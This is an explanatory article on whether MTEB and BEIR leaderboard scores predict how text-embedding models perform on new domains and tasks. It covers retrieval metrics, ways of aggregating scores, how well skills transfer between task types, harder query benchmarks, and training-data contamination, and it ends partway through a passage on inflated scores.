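# How well MTEB and BEIR scores predict the performance of text-embedding models on new domains and tasks

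## What BEIR and MTEB measure, and what it would mean for them to predict

A text-embedding model is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Search engines use these models to find passages that answer a question, chatbots use them to look up documents before replying, and analysts use them to group texts by topic or sort texts into categories. Hundreds of models exist, and people usually choose among them by their average score on a public collection of tests. The two best-known collections are BEIR, which covers search, and MTEB, which covers search and several other tasks. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the field's de facto reference leaderboard.

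BEIR and MTEB do not contain a given law firm's or hospital's own documents. If it picks a model from the leaderboard, it is assuming that a model that does well on Wikipedia questions, forum posts and scientific abstracts will also do well on contracts or clinical notes. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the scores measure and what "predict" means, since scores can predict one aspect of performance well and another badly.

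### How a model ranks documents

In a search system, the embedding model encodes every document once, in advance, and the system stores the vectors. When a user types a query, the model encodes that too, and the system looks for the document vectors most similar to it. The vectors are long: 768 numbers is a common width. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

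$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. Suppose vectors had two numbers, with the query at (3, 4), document A at (4, 3) and document B at (5, 0). All three have length 5. A's cosine with the query is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and B's is 15/25 = 0.60, so A ranks above B. Researchers call this method dense retrieval.

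The older method counts shared words. BM25, a keyword-matching formula that long predates neural search, scores a document by adding up one contribution for each query word that occurs in it. In the version given in *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on dense retrievers, a single word contributes

$$w\cdot\frac{(1+k_1)\,f}{f+k_1\,(1-b+bL)},\qquad\text{where}\quad w=\log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

In this formula, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *L* is the document's length divided by the average length in the collection. *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word, so the weight *w* makes rare words count for more. The constant *b* sets how much the score penalizes long documents. The constant *k*₁ makes each further occurrence of the word add less than the one before. With *k*₁ = 0.9, a common default, and a document of average length,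 the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.31 for two and 1.74 for ten. It stays below 1.9 however often the word occurs.

BM25 cannot connect "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", because the two phrases share no words. But it needs no training, so it has no training domain that new text could differ from. That makes it a natural baseline for any claim that a model works on new text.

### Relevance labels and nDCG@10

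Scoring a ranking requires relevance labels, a record of which documents count as correct answers to each query. Some datasets have yes-or-no labels and others have graded ones, and the number of labels varies widely. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) counts 66,336 labels for the 50 queries of TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research papers, but only 339 for the 300 queries of SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with evidence.

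The standard way to combine a ranking and its labels into one number is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results:

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

Here *rel*ᵢ is the label of the document in position *i*, and IDCG@10 is the DCG of the best possible ordering. With yes-or-no labels, each relevant document adds 1 divided by a logarithm that grows with its position to the DCG, and other documents add 0.

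If a query has two relevant documents, the ideal ranking puts them in positions 1 and 2, for an IDCG of 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 = 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. A model that puts them in positions 1 and 4 gets a DCG of 1 + 0.431 = 1.431, so its nDCG@10 is 1.431/1.631 = 0.88. A model that puts them in positions 3 and 8 gets a DCG of 0.500 + 0.315 = 0.815, so its nDCG@10 is 0.50. Recall@10 would be the same for both models, because both found the two documents within the first ten results and recall ignores their order.

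The score for a dataset is the mean over its queries, and people often multiply it by 100, so a difference of 0.01 becomes one point.

### BEIR and its result of 2021

By 2021, many studies had shown that neural search could beat BM25, but most had trained and tested their models on different queries from the same large dataset. The most common choice was MS MARCO, which has about 533,000 training pairs, each matching a web-search query with a passage that answers it. Few organisations have comparable training data for their own documents.

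*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) evaluates models zero-shot, meaning on datasets they have not been trained on. It uses 18 English datasets covering nine retrieval tasks: question answering, fact checking, biomedical search, news search, tweet search, argument retrieval, finding duplicate questions, finding entities in Wikipedia, and predicting which papers a given paper cites. The smallest collection, NFCorpus, has 3,633 documents, and the largest, BioASQ, has almost 15 million. Average query length ranges from 3 to 192 words across the datasets. The overall score is the unweighted average of the dataset scores, so the 50 queries of TREC-COVID count as much as the 10,000 of Quora.

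The BEIR paper compared ten systems, most of them trained on MS MARCO. It also tested all ten on MS MARCO but excluded those results from the zero-shot average.

| System | Method | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO | BEIR average relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + cross-encoder | BM25's top 100, re-ordered by a network that processes query and document together | 0.413 | +11% |
| ColBERT | One vector per word piece instead of one per text | 0.401 | +2.5% |
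| docT5query | BM25 on documents extended with generated queries | 0.338 | +1.6% |
| BM25 | Keyword matching | 0.228 | baseline |
| TAS-B | Dense | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| GenQ | TAS-B plus training on queries generated for each collection | 0.408 | −3.6% |
| ANCE | Dense | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| SPARTA | Learned word weights | 0.351 | −20.3% |
| DeepCT | Learned word weights, with BM25 | 0.296 | −27.9% |
| DPR | Dense, trained on question answering | 0.177 | −47.7% |

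On MS MARCO, TAS-B was 18 points ahead of BM25. On the 18 other datasets it was slightly behind on average, and it lost to BM25 on ten of them. The worst case was Touché-2020, an argument-retrieval dataset, where TAS-B scored 0.162 and BM25 0.367. Thakur and colleagues concluded that performance in the training domain is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. They also found one concrete way in which habits from training carried over badly. On TREC-COVID the ten documents TAS-B ranked highest had a median length of 10 words, against 160 for ANCE, and they put the difference down to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. (Some of the dense models' deficit was an artefact, because annotators had never judged many of the documents those models retrieved.)

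Most dense models now beat BM25 on BEIR. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced E5, the first model to do so without labelled data. A year later, Kamalloo and colleagues reported scores over the 18 datasets of 0.429 for BM25 and 0.448 for the dense model Contriever. The most complete recent comparison, *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026), covers 33 systems run under near-identical conditions on the 14 freely available BEIR datasets. BM25 scored 0.427. NV-Embed-v2, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.612, and EmbeddingGemma, with only 300 million, scored 0.560. Of the 25 dense models, 19 beat BM25 and one, TAS-B, tied with it. The five that scored lower, including DPR and ANCE, are all early designs.

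The lead over BM25 is real, but it is probably smaller on unfamiliar text than these averages suggest, because developers have trained some newer models on data from BEIR's own datasets. Velev used a version of one such model, RetroMAE. BM25 also still wins in some cases. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) found that it outperformed most zero-shot dense models on formulaic legal language. In code search, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) reports that BM25 beats dense retrieval on about a quarter of the queries in one test set and a fifth in another. Choosing the better method for each query would add about 9 points over dense retrieval alone. That gain depends on knowing in advance which method will win, and a classifier built to predict BM25's wins from the query's embedding did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52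 (chance is 0.5).

### MTEB, MMTEB and the English version 2

BEIR covers only search. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) built MTEB to find out whether a model that is good at one use of embeddings is good at the others. They assembled 58 datasets in 112 languages, grouped into eight types of task. The retrieval part reuses BEIR's datasets and scoring. One of the eight types, bitext mining (matching sentences with their translations), needs two languages. The other seven make up the English benchmark, which had 56 datasets in its first version and has 41 in its second.

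| Task type | What the embeddings have to do | Main score | English v1 | English v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Serve as input to a simple classifier | Accuracy | 12 | 8 |
| Clustering | Fall into groups that match known topics | V-measure | 11 | 8 |
| Pair classification | Separate duplicates or paraphrases from other pairs | Average precision | 3 | 3 |
| Reranking | Order a short list of texts for a query | Mean average precision | 4 | 2 |
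| Retrieval | Find relevant documents in a whole collection | nDCG@10 | 15 | 10 |
| Semantic textual similarity (STS) | Match human ratings of how alike two sentences are | Rank correlation | 10 | 9 |
| Summarisation | Match human ratings of machine-written summaries | Rank correlation | 1 | 1 |

Muennighoff and colleagues tested 33 models and found none that led on every type of task. ST5-XXL, a model tuned for sentence similarity, had the best score on semantic textual similarity (STS), 82.6, but scored only 42.2 on retrieval. SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, which was tuned for search, had the best retrieval score, 50.3, but a lower STS score of 78.1. So a model can perform worse than expected on a new task as well as in a new domain.

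*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expanded MTEB through an open collaboration that collected more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. It widened the list of task categories to ten, with additions such as following search instructions. The collaboration built several benchmarks from these tasks, including a multilingual one with 132 tasks, a European one with 74 and an Indic one with 23.

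To build the English version 2, they fitted a linear regression for each task that estimates a model's score on that task from its scores on all the others. They dropped the most predictable task, reasoning that it added little information, and repeated the procedure until even the most predictable remaining task had a rank correlation below 0.9 between predicted and actual scores. (Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two orderings agree.) They kept some tasks regardless of predictability to avoid losing a whole category. To keep the benchmark zero-shot, they removed MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two datasets that developers often train on. They also shrank the document collections, so that a model with 7 billion parameters takes about three hours to test on one modern graphics processor, whereas version 1 could take two days on an older one.

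Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025) announces version 2 of the MTEB software, which is easy to confuse with version 2 of the English benchmark.

### Three kinds of prediction

*Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the problem using the example of a hospital deciding whether to switch to a new model that has just topped a public benchmark. The hospital has its own document collection but no relevance labels. With labels, it could test every candidate model and find their true ranking. Without them, it has to predict the ranking another way. The quality of a prediction method is the correlation between its ranking and the true one.

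A benchmark score could serve as such a method. But the order is only one of the things it might get right.

The benchmark might predict the **score**, so that a model scoring 60 on it would score about 60 on the hospital's documents. There is little reason to expect this, because scores depend heavily on how hard the queries are and how the labels were made. Even within BEIR, the cross-encoder system's scores ranged from 0.166 on one dataset to 0.825 on another.

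It might predict the **order** of the models. The usual measure here is Spearman's rho, which uses only ranks:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^{2}}{n(n^{2}-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s rank on the benchmark and its rank in the new domain. (The formula is exact when there are no ties.) Identical orders give 1, reversed orders −1, and unrelated ones something near 0.

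Or it might predict the **winner**. Someone who will deploy a single model cares mostly about this, and the natural measure is regret, the points lost in the domain by using the benchmark's top model instead of the domain's best one:

$$\text{regret}=\max_{m}\,s(m)-s(m^{*})$$

Here *s(m)* is the score of model *m* in the domain and *m*\* is the model that came first on the benchmark.

Four invented models and three invented domains show how these can come apart.

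| | Benchmark | Insurance claims | Patents | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 41 | 60 | 45 |
| Model B | 58 | 36 | 44 | 57 |
| Model C | 55 | 34 | 47 | 43 |
| Model D | 49 | 25 | 52 | 40 |
| Rho with the benchmark | | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Regret | | 0 | 0 | 12 |

On insurance claims, every model scores more than 20 points below its benchmark figure, so the benchmark is useless for forecasting scores. It still ranks the models correctly, so rho is 1 and a buyer who chose model A, the benchmark's top model, has the best one. On patents, B falls from second to fourth and D rises from fourth to second, so rho = 1 − 6(4 + 4)/60 = 0.2, but A is still the best model and the buyer loses nothing. On recipes, only A and B change places, so rho is a fairly high 0.8, but the buyer has a model that scores 12 points below B.

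The 2021 BEIR result looks somewhat different by the same measures, with MS MARCO treated as the benchmark and the BEIR average as the new domain. Across the ten systems in the earlier table, rho is about 0.56, or roughly 0.75 without BM25. MS MARCO scores thus predicted the order of the neural systems fairly well but were badly wrong about BM25's rank. BM25 with a cross-encoder ranked first on MS MARCO, on the BEIR average and on 15 of the 18 individual datasets. On the other three, regret was 2.9 points for Quora, 9.6 for Touché-2020 and 18.2 for ArguAna, another argument-retrieval dataset. This is weak evidence about benchmarks in general, because ten systems is a small sample and the winner needed more computation than most of its rivals.

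Rho also depends on which models are compared. Enevoldsen and colleagues report a rho of 0.90 between the two English versions of MTEB, for a set of models whose averages on version 2 range from 48.6 to 67.0. Across such a wide range, almost any sensible test will rank the weakest models below the strongest. The two versions would probably agree less for a buyer comparing five models within two points of each other.

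A real case resembling the patents column is *DisastIR* (2025), a benchmark for searching text about disaster management. Rho between its ranking and the MTEB retrieval ranking is 0.225, with a p-value of 0.251, so a correlation at least this strong would occur about a quarter of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. Still, the same model, inf-retriever-v1, is first on both. A buyer who can run it and cares about the overall average could therefore pick the best model from the MTEB ranking, though it leads on fewer than 20% of the individual disaster tasks. A buyer with less computing power has to choose from further down the MTEB ranking, where the order is unreliable. For example, snowflake-arctic-embed-l ranks well on MTEB and poorly on disaster text, and the E5 models do the reverse.

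## Reading a benchmark average: which tasks it contains and how they are combined

A model tested on version 2 of the English MTEB gets 41 scores, one per dataset, which are combined to give it a single rank on a leaderboard. The method of combining them can change which model comes first. The mix of tasks can also change the order, because a model that is good at search may be mediocre at sorting or comparing texts.

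### From 41 scores to one rank

The simplest method is the mean over datasets, which weights each task type by the number of datasets it has in the benchmark. Retrieval, with 10 of the 41 datasets, has 24% of the weight, STS has 22%, and summarisation, with one dataset, has 2%. These weights have little to do with how often people need each task.

Another method takes the mean within each task type, then averages the seven results, so each type has a weight of 14%. This prevents the types with many datasets from dominating the average, but it also makes the one summarisation dataset count as much as all ten retrieval datasets together.

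Borda count, a voting rule, ignores the size of the differences. Each dataset counts as a voter that ranks the models, and a model earns one point for every rival it beats there:

$$B(m)=\sum_{t}\#\{m'\neq m:\ s_t(m)>s_t(m')\}$$

Here *s*ₜ(*m*) is the score of model *m* on dataset *t*. Scores for three invented models on three search datasets and one STS dataset show how much the methods' results can differ.

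| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | STS | Mean over datasets | Mean over task types | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 | **60.0** | 60.0 | 4 |
| Model B | 50 | 47 | 47 | 80 | 56.0 | **64.0** | 2 |
| Model C | 52 | 52 | 52 | 62 | 54.5 | 57.0 | **6** |

Model A has the best mean over datasets because of a single score of 80. Model B has the best mean over task types because its one STS score counts for half of that mean. Model C has the lowest mean on both measures, but it ranks first on two datasets and second on the other two, so it wins the Borda count.

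All of these results are correct, but they measure different things. If a buyer's task were like a dataset drawn at random from the benchmark, model A would have the highest expected score. Model B would have the highest if a task type were drawn at random first, and then a dataset within it. Model C is most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen dataset, since it wins 6 of its 8 comparisons.

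Averaging by task type instead of by dataset can also change the order of real models. In the 2022 results of Muennighoff and colleagues, the search model SGPT-5.8B-msmarco averages 58.8 over the datasets, and MPNet, a much smaller general-purpose model, averages 57.8. Averaging their seven task-type scores instead puts MPNet ahead, with 57.5 to SGPT's 57.2. SGPT's advantage is in retrieval, which had 15 of the 56 datasets at the time but was only one of the seven task types.

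A Borda count uses a model's rank on every dataset, while a count of first places ignores how it ranks on the datasets where it isn't first. In Velev's BEIR results, NV-Embed-v2 has the highest mean, 0.612, and is first on five of the 14 datasets. GTE-large has a mean of 0.587 and is first on six, but NV-Embed-v2 beats it on eight datasets and loses to it on six. GTE-large is often either first or some way down the list.

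Enevoldsen and colleagues adopted Borda count for MMTEB, and hakari-bench, a 2026 retrieval leaderboard, sorts by it by default, with two means as alternatives. One argument for it is that MTEB's metrics are not really comparable. Among the 2022 models, retrieval scores ran from 7.9 to 50.3 and summarisation scores only from 23.3 to 31.6, so even at equal weight, retrieval could move a model's mean about five times as far as summarisation. Borda count removes that problem, but it treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 20.

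A missing result can raise a model's mean but lower its Borda total. Suppose nobody has run model C on Search 3. Its mean over the datasets it did complete rises from 54.5 to 55.3, because the missing score was below its average. If it gets no points for Search 3, its Borda total falls from 6 to 4, level with model A. A leaderboard can avoid both distortions by leaving the average blank, but then one failed run can remove a model from the ranking, so its absence is not evidence that it is weak. In 2024 a developer described this problem on the MTEB leaderboard's forum (Mihaiii, in *Which retrieval task is missing?*). The developer's model had no reranking figure because one reranking dataset would not run, and no retrieval figure either, although every retrieval test seemed to have finished.

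*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) examines how much these choices matter for current models. It takes the December 2025 scores from the multilingual MTEB leaderboard and re-ranks the models in 15 ways, combining five formulas for merging scores with three for weighting datasets. It then repeats the re-ranking after removing some of the datasets that duplicate one another. It includes only open models whose developers declare no training on the datasets.

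Duplication among the datasets is common. Model scores on five of the nine English clustering datasets, four of them made from scientific preprints, correlate above 0.9. A plain mean gives these five more than half the weight in the English clustering score, although together they provide little more information than one of them would.

Agreement with the leaderboard's own order varied by task type, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 for classification, 0.50 to 0.92 for retrieval and 0.45 to 0.72 for English clustering. The averaging method therefore matters little when choosing a model for classification, but it does matter when choosing one for search, even if only the retrieval scores are compared.

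### Does skill at one task carry over to another?

No model led on every task type in MTEB's 2022 results. Muennighoff and colleagues published scores for 31 models on all seven English task types. To show how closely retrieval is related to the other six, the table below gives the rank correlation between the models' order on retrieval and their order on each other type. The last column leaves out the ten models that score below 22 on retrieval, since hardly anyone would choose them for search.

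| Task type | Rho with retrieval, all 31 models | Rho with retrieval, 21 better search models |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Pair classification | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Clustering | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Classification | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| STS | 0.41 | −0.32 |
| Summarisation | −0.16 | −0.52 |

Reranking is close to retrieval, as one would expect, since both ask which texts answer a query. For the other types, much of the apparent agreement comes from models that are bad at everything. Among models worth considering for search, classification scores say nothing about retrieval. The relation with STS is slightly negative, but with 21 models a correlation of −0.32 could easily be chance. The safe reading is that STS is uninformative about search. (The summarisation figure rests on one dataset and a narrow range of scores, so it deserves little trust.)

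Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the split between STS and search to the kinds of text being compared. In STS, both texts are of the same kind, and the model should place them close together if they mean the same thing. Search matches a short query to a longer passage that answers it, and a good answer need not resemble the query.

Two versions of SGPT-5.8B in their results fit this explanation well. One was tuned on sentence pairs and the other on MS MARCO, a search dataset. The MS MARCO version scores far higher on retrieval overall (50.3 against 32.3), but the sentence-pair version does better on the Quora dataset, where the task is to find questions that mean the same as a given question.

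In 2022, ST5-XXL had the highest overall MTEB average of all the models, 59.5, but ranked only eleventh on retrieval. Anyone who chose it for search because of that average would have had a model that scored 8.0 points lower on retrieval than SGPT-5.8B-msmarco.

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, published in July 2026, examines whether good retrievers also do well on other tasks and reports that no model is best at all of them. This is weaker confirmation than the date suggests, because the paper's new measurements cover only four retrieval datasets, and its scores for the other task types are published MTEB results for older models. In the new measurements, LaBSE and a multilingual MPNet, both trained for sentence similarity, did badly at retrieval. The paper concludes that a model's training objective matters more than its size.

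Newer models have had broader training, and the best evidence on them comes from an experiment in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026). It compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models, the kind that power chatbots, on 37 tasks of five types. The language models read the text for each task and wrote an answer. For retrieval, the whole document collection had to fit in the prompt, so the collections were small, with 82 to 415 documents.

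| Model | Classification | Clustering | STS | Pair classification | Retrieval | Mean over task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 85.2 | 66.6 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 64.5 | 77.6 |
| Octen-8B | 90.1 | 65.1 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 56.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 89.3 | 64.6 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 75.9 |
| KaLM-12B | 88.8 | 63.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 | 49.9 | 74.8 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 90.8 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 48.8 | 73.9 |
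| F2LLM-14B | 77.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 52.1 | 73.3 |

Embedding models still specialise. SFR-Embedding-2 is the best model for classification and clustering but is 11 points behind the leader on STS. F2LLM-14B almost matches it on clustering but is 13 points behind it on classification. Among the ten models with the highest overall means, the correlation (rho) between retrieval and classification scores is −0.12. This figure should be read with some caution because ten models is a small sample. Selecting models for a high average also tends to lower such correlations, because a model that is weak on one task type must be strong on another to reach the top ten.

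In the 2026 table, however, Octen-8B has the best average of any embedding model and is also the best embedding model for retrieval. On the other four task types, it scores between 0.1 and 1.6 points below the best embedding model. Choosing by average on these tasks therefore gives a model within two points of the best on every type, whereas in 2022 the gap could be eight points.

The average scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, and Octen-8B, an embedding model, differ by 0.4 points, which is well within chance (p = 0.85), but one pass over the benchmark cost $154 with Gemini and $0.11 with Octen. The averages also hide larger differences between task types. Gemini led by 8.5 points on retrieval and trailed the best embedding model by 5.6 points on classification, partly because the embedding models' classifiers used all the labelled training examples while the language models had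 none.

### Differences within the retrieval column

Even a single column can combine several skills. Velev tested 33 retrievers on seven datasets and found that NV-Embed-v2 scored best on four: BEIR, LoTTE (questions from Stack Exchange forums), and two sets of web-search queries with graded relevance labels. SPLADE-v3, which matches texts through learned word weights, scored best on MS MARCO. GritLM, which like NV-Embed-v2 is built on the language model Mistral 7B, scored best on InstructIR and FollowIR, where each query comes with an instruction about what counts as relevant.

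One of FollowIR's measures, p-MRR, tests whether a model's ranking changes in the right direction when the instruction changes. A model that ignores the change scores zero. GritLM scored 5.5, NV-Embed-v2 scored −0.4, and 22 of the 33 retrievers scored below zero. A strong retrieval average therefore does not indicate that a model will follow a request such as "exclude newspaper articles". But p-MRR is not enough by itself either, because the highest score, 6.3, went to SPARTA, which was among the weakest systems at finding relevant documents.

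Published averages can also depend on prompt wording. Many recent models expect a short written prompt with each query, and their developers often write a different prompt for each benchmark dataset. Velev instead used one general prompt per model. KaLM-Embedding then scored 9 points below its published BEIR score, and NV-Embed-v2 scored 2.7 points below. Velev attributes these differences mainly to the prompt wording. A company searching its own documents won't have a prompt that the developer has tuned for them, so its results may well be closer to the lower score.

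### Queries unlike those in BEIR

Most BEIR queries are about one thing. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, argue that people now give search systems longer and more demanding requests, and that BEIR cannot measure how well models handle them. They also object that some BEIR datasets use written answers as the documents to find. An answer tends to repeat the words of its question, which makes retrieval look easier than it is. Other datasets, they add, test tasks that are not ordinary search, such as citation prediction and fact checking.

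Their benchmark, CRUMB, collects eight tasks whose queries contain several conditions:

- half-remembered descriptions of films
- patient histories, to match with clinical trials
- legal questions about a particular US state
- requests for scientific papers that meet several criteria
- mathematical problems, to match with useful theorems
- programming problems, to match with code
- Stack Exchange questions that need reasoning
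- logical combinations, such as "German spy comedy films, or 2000s comedy-drama mystery films"

In five of the eight tasks, the average query is more than 700 characters long. The best model had an average nDCG@10 of only 0.346. The highest average recall at 100 was 0.587, so on average about four in ten relevant documents were missing from the first hundred results. The best score on the logical combinations was lower than the best score on any other task. A film page that mentions spies and comedy closely resembles the example query, but it is the wrong answer if the film is French and from the 1970s.

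CRUMB could be harder for all the models, so low scores on it do not by themselves show that BEIR ranks the models wrongly. But Killingback and Zamani found that the weaker models fell furthest behind on theorems and code, where the documents look least like common training data. When they had a language model rewrite or expand the queries, the weaker models improved but the strongest one got worse on every metric, so a method that helps one model may not help another.

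BRIGHT, a 2024 benchmark, focuses on queries where finding the right document takes reasoning. For example, the answer to a question about why a plant is wilting might be on a page about root rot that never mentions wilting. El Assadi and colleagues report that the best embedding model in the original BRIGHT paper scored 18.3. In their own 2026 experiment, a strong embedding model scored 22.3, which rose to 35.1 when a language model re-ordered its top results.

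In the same experiment on BEIR, by contrast, the strong embedding model scored higher alone (63.1) than the best combination with a reranker (60.3). Adding a reranker brought a far larger gain on reasoning-heavy queries than the difference between the two embedding models' scores, but no gain on ordinary queries. A buyer with difficult queries who relied on BEIR would therefore be misled about the design of the whole system as well as the choice of model. BRIGHT also has a weakness, which Killingback and Zamani point out. For its Stack Exchange subjects, each collection of full documents holds only 500 to 2,000 items, far fewer than most real collections.

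*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Orion Weller, Michael Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model with one vector per text cannot return every possible combination of documents as its top results unless the vectors have enough dimensions.

The simplest case is a model whose vectors have two numbers. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions, so each document is in effect a point on a circle, and the two documents closest to any query are always neighbours. Four documents form six pairs, but only four of those pairs are neighbours, so no query can retrieve either of the other two pairs as its top two results. With 100 documents, queries can retrieve only 100 of the 4,950 pairs. Longer vectors allow many more combinations, but for any fixed length, a large enough collection will have some that no query can retrieve, however well the model is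 trained.

The same paper introduced LIMIT, a dataset designed to test retrievers against this constraint. BEIR hardly tests for it, because the constraint concerns combinations of two or more correct documents. In a dataset such as SciFact, which has barely more relevance labels than queries, most queries have only one. The constraint matters most where users combine attributes freely, as in product catalogue searches or CRUMB's film queries.

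### The case for the overall average

One argument for using the overall average is that many people do not know what their task will be. A company may want one model for search, tagging and finding duplicates, and then add other uses later. For that company, a broad average seems a better guide than the score for any one type of task, and the evidence largely supports this.

Enevoldsen and colleagues pruned tasks from their benchmarks when results on other tasks could predict them. For the multilingual benchmark, they started with 343 tasks, used a cutoff of 0.8 instead of 0.9, and kept 132. So for a large share of the tasks, results on other tasks predicted the ranking of the models well. This somewhat overstates how well an average predicts performance, because their regression could weight each task separately and the models varied widely in quality.

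Gjorgjevikj and colleagues counted how many of nine task types each model ranked in the top ten for, across all their ranking methods. The most consistent models did so for six or seven. Only llama-embed-nemotron-8b was among the most consistent in all five languages they studied in depth (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish). When they counted only first places, the most consistent models led on just two task types. A good average therefore identifies a model that will rarely do poorly but will seldom be the best for a given task.

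The model with the best average may also not be the best for a particular language or task type. On MMTEB's multilingual benchmark in 2025, the best publicly available model overall was multilingual-e5-large-instruct, with 560 million parameters, but models with billions of parameters did better on some languages and task types. For someone who needed only one of those languages, the scores for that language would have been a better guide than the average.

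The overall average is a reasonable guide for someone who doesn't yet know their task, and a model that ranks high on both the mean over task types and the Borda count is a safer choice than one that ranks high on only one of them. Once the task is known, the column for that task is more useful than the average, and it is on the same page. The order of the models can change again in a specialised field, so neither figure is enough to establish which model will do best there.

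### Which column to read

| Use | Column to read | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Search, or finding passages for a chatbot | Retrieval | FollowIR, BRIGHT or CRUMB results, if queries are long or contain conditions |
| Re-ordering a short list of results | Reranking | Retrieval, because English version 2 has only two reranking datasets |
| Sorting texts into known categories | Classification | Datasets with a similar number of categories |
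| Grouping texts by topic | Clustering | Datasets other than scientific preprints, if the texts are of another kind |
| Deciding whether two texts are duplicates | Pair classification | The Quora retrieval score, if the system must also search for the duplicates |
| Scoring how alike two sentences are | STS | Nothing in this column is informative about search |
| Matching sentences with translations | Bitext mining | Results for the specific pair of languages |
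| Several uses, or none known yet | Mean over task types and Borda count | Whether any single column is very low |

The retrieval column reports nDCG@10, which depends on the order of the top results. When a reranker will process the results afterwards, recall at 100 or 1,000 is more useful, because the reranker can fix the order but only if the relevant documents are among the candidates it receives. The two metrics can favour different models. On MS MARCO, Velev found that SPLADE-v3 ranked the right passage highest on average, while NV-Embed-v2 more often had it in the first 1,000, with a recall of 0.993 against 0.987.

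## Checking whether a score is still zero-shot

A high retrieval score is evidence of how a model will perform on new text only if the benchmark's text was new to the model. The BEIR and MTEB datasets are public and many include training examples, so developers can easily train on them, and they have an incentive to because a high rank helps them sell a model or attract users. Training on benchmark data, or on data made from it or closely resembling it, is usually called contamination. Developers use different amounts of this data, so contamination can put the wrong model first as well as raise scores.

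### How scores become inflated

Many datasets have a training split and a test split that the same people collected in the same way. A model trained on the first has not seen the test queries, but it has learned what the queries look like, which kind of document counts as an answer, and often the document collection itself. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ordinary leakage, where the test examples themselves end up in the training data. The advantage can be large even without leakage. For example, TAS-B was trained on MS MARCO's training split, and its lead over BM25 on MS MARCO did not carry over to BEIR.

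This kind of training is easy to detect if the developer publishes the training data or lists its sources. Otherwise it is very hard to detect, because a high score on one dataset may just mean that the model is good at it. *DenseOn with the LateOn* releases two retrieval models that outperform earlier ones on BEIR, together with large training datasets. It also reports decontamination experiments and concludes that the gains do not come from leakage. Decontamination usually means removing training texts that match test texts and checking whether the scores drop. It works well for copies but less well for paraphrases.

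A developer can also have a language model write queries for a benchmark's documents, then train on the resulting pairs. *CustomIR* (2025) recommends synthetic training data to organisations that search a known collection of documents, as a cheap way to improve results in their domain. This is sensible for a company's own documents. Training on a benchmark's documents can raise the score in the same way, but the gain may not extend to other collections. The method also doesn't guarantee a gain, as GenQ used it on BEIR and did slightly worse than TAS-B.

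A looser method is to imitate a benchmark's subject matter, which doesn't require its documents. Octen, the developer of Octen-8B, made millions of synthetic query-document pairs for the four specialist fields and 20 languages of RTEB, a retrieval benchmark launched in 2025. It took texts such as contracts, financial reports, medical dialogues and code, generated typical queries for them, and added spelling mistakes and synonyms to imitate real users. It then trained a separate model for each field and averaged the models' weights.

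A search for copied test text would not detect this method, and it's not obvious that Octen did anything wrong. A model trained on many legal queries may really be better at legal search. Its RTEB score is a weaker guide to its performance on patents or engineering manuals, which made up less of its training data.

Scores can become inflated even when the training data has nothing to do with the benchmark. stephantul, in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, points out that because MTEB is completely open, a developer can test one version after another in private and disclose only the tricks that worked. Some of the resulting improvement is luck. Suppose several versions of a model are equally good on unfamiliar text, but their benchmark averages vary with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points, because each version happens to suit the chosen datasets more or less well. If those averages follow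 a normal distribution, the expected lead of the best of *k* versions over the average one is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lead}]=c_k\,\sigma,\qquad c_{10}\approx1.54,\quad c_{100}\approx2.51$$

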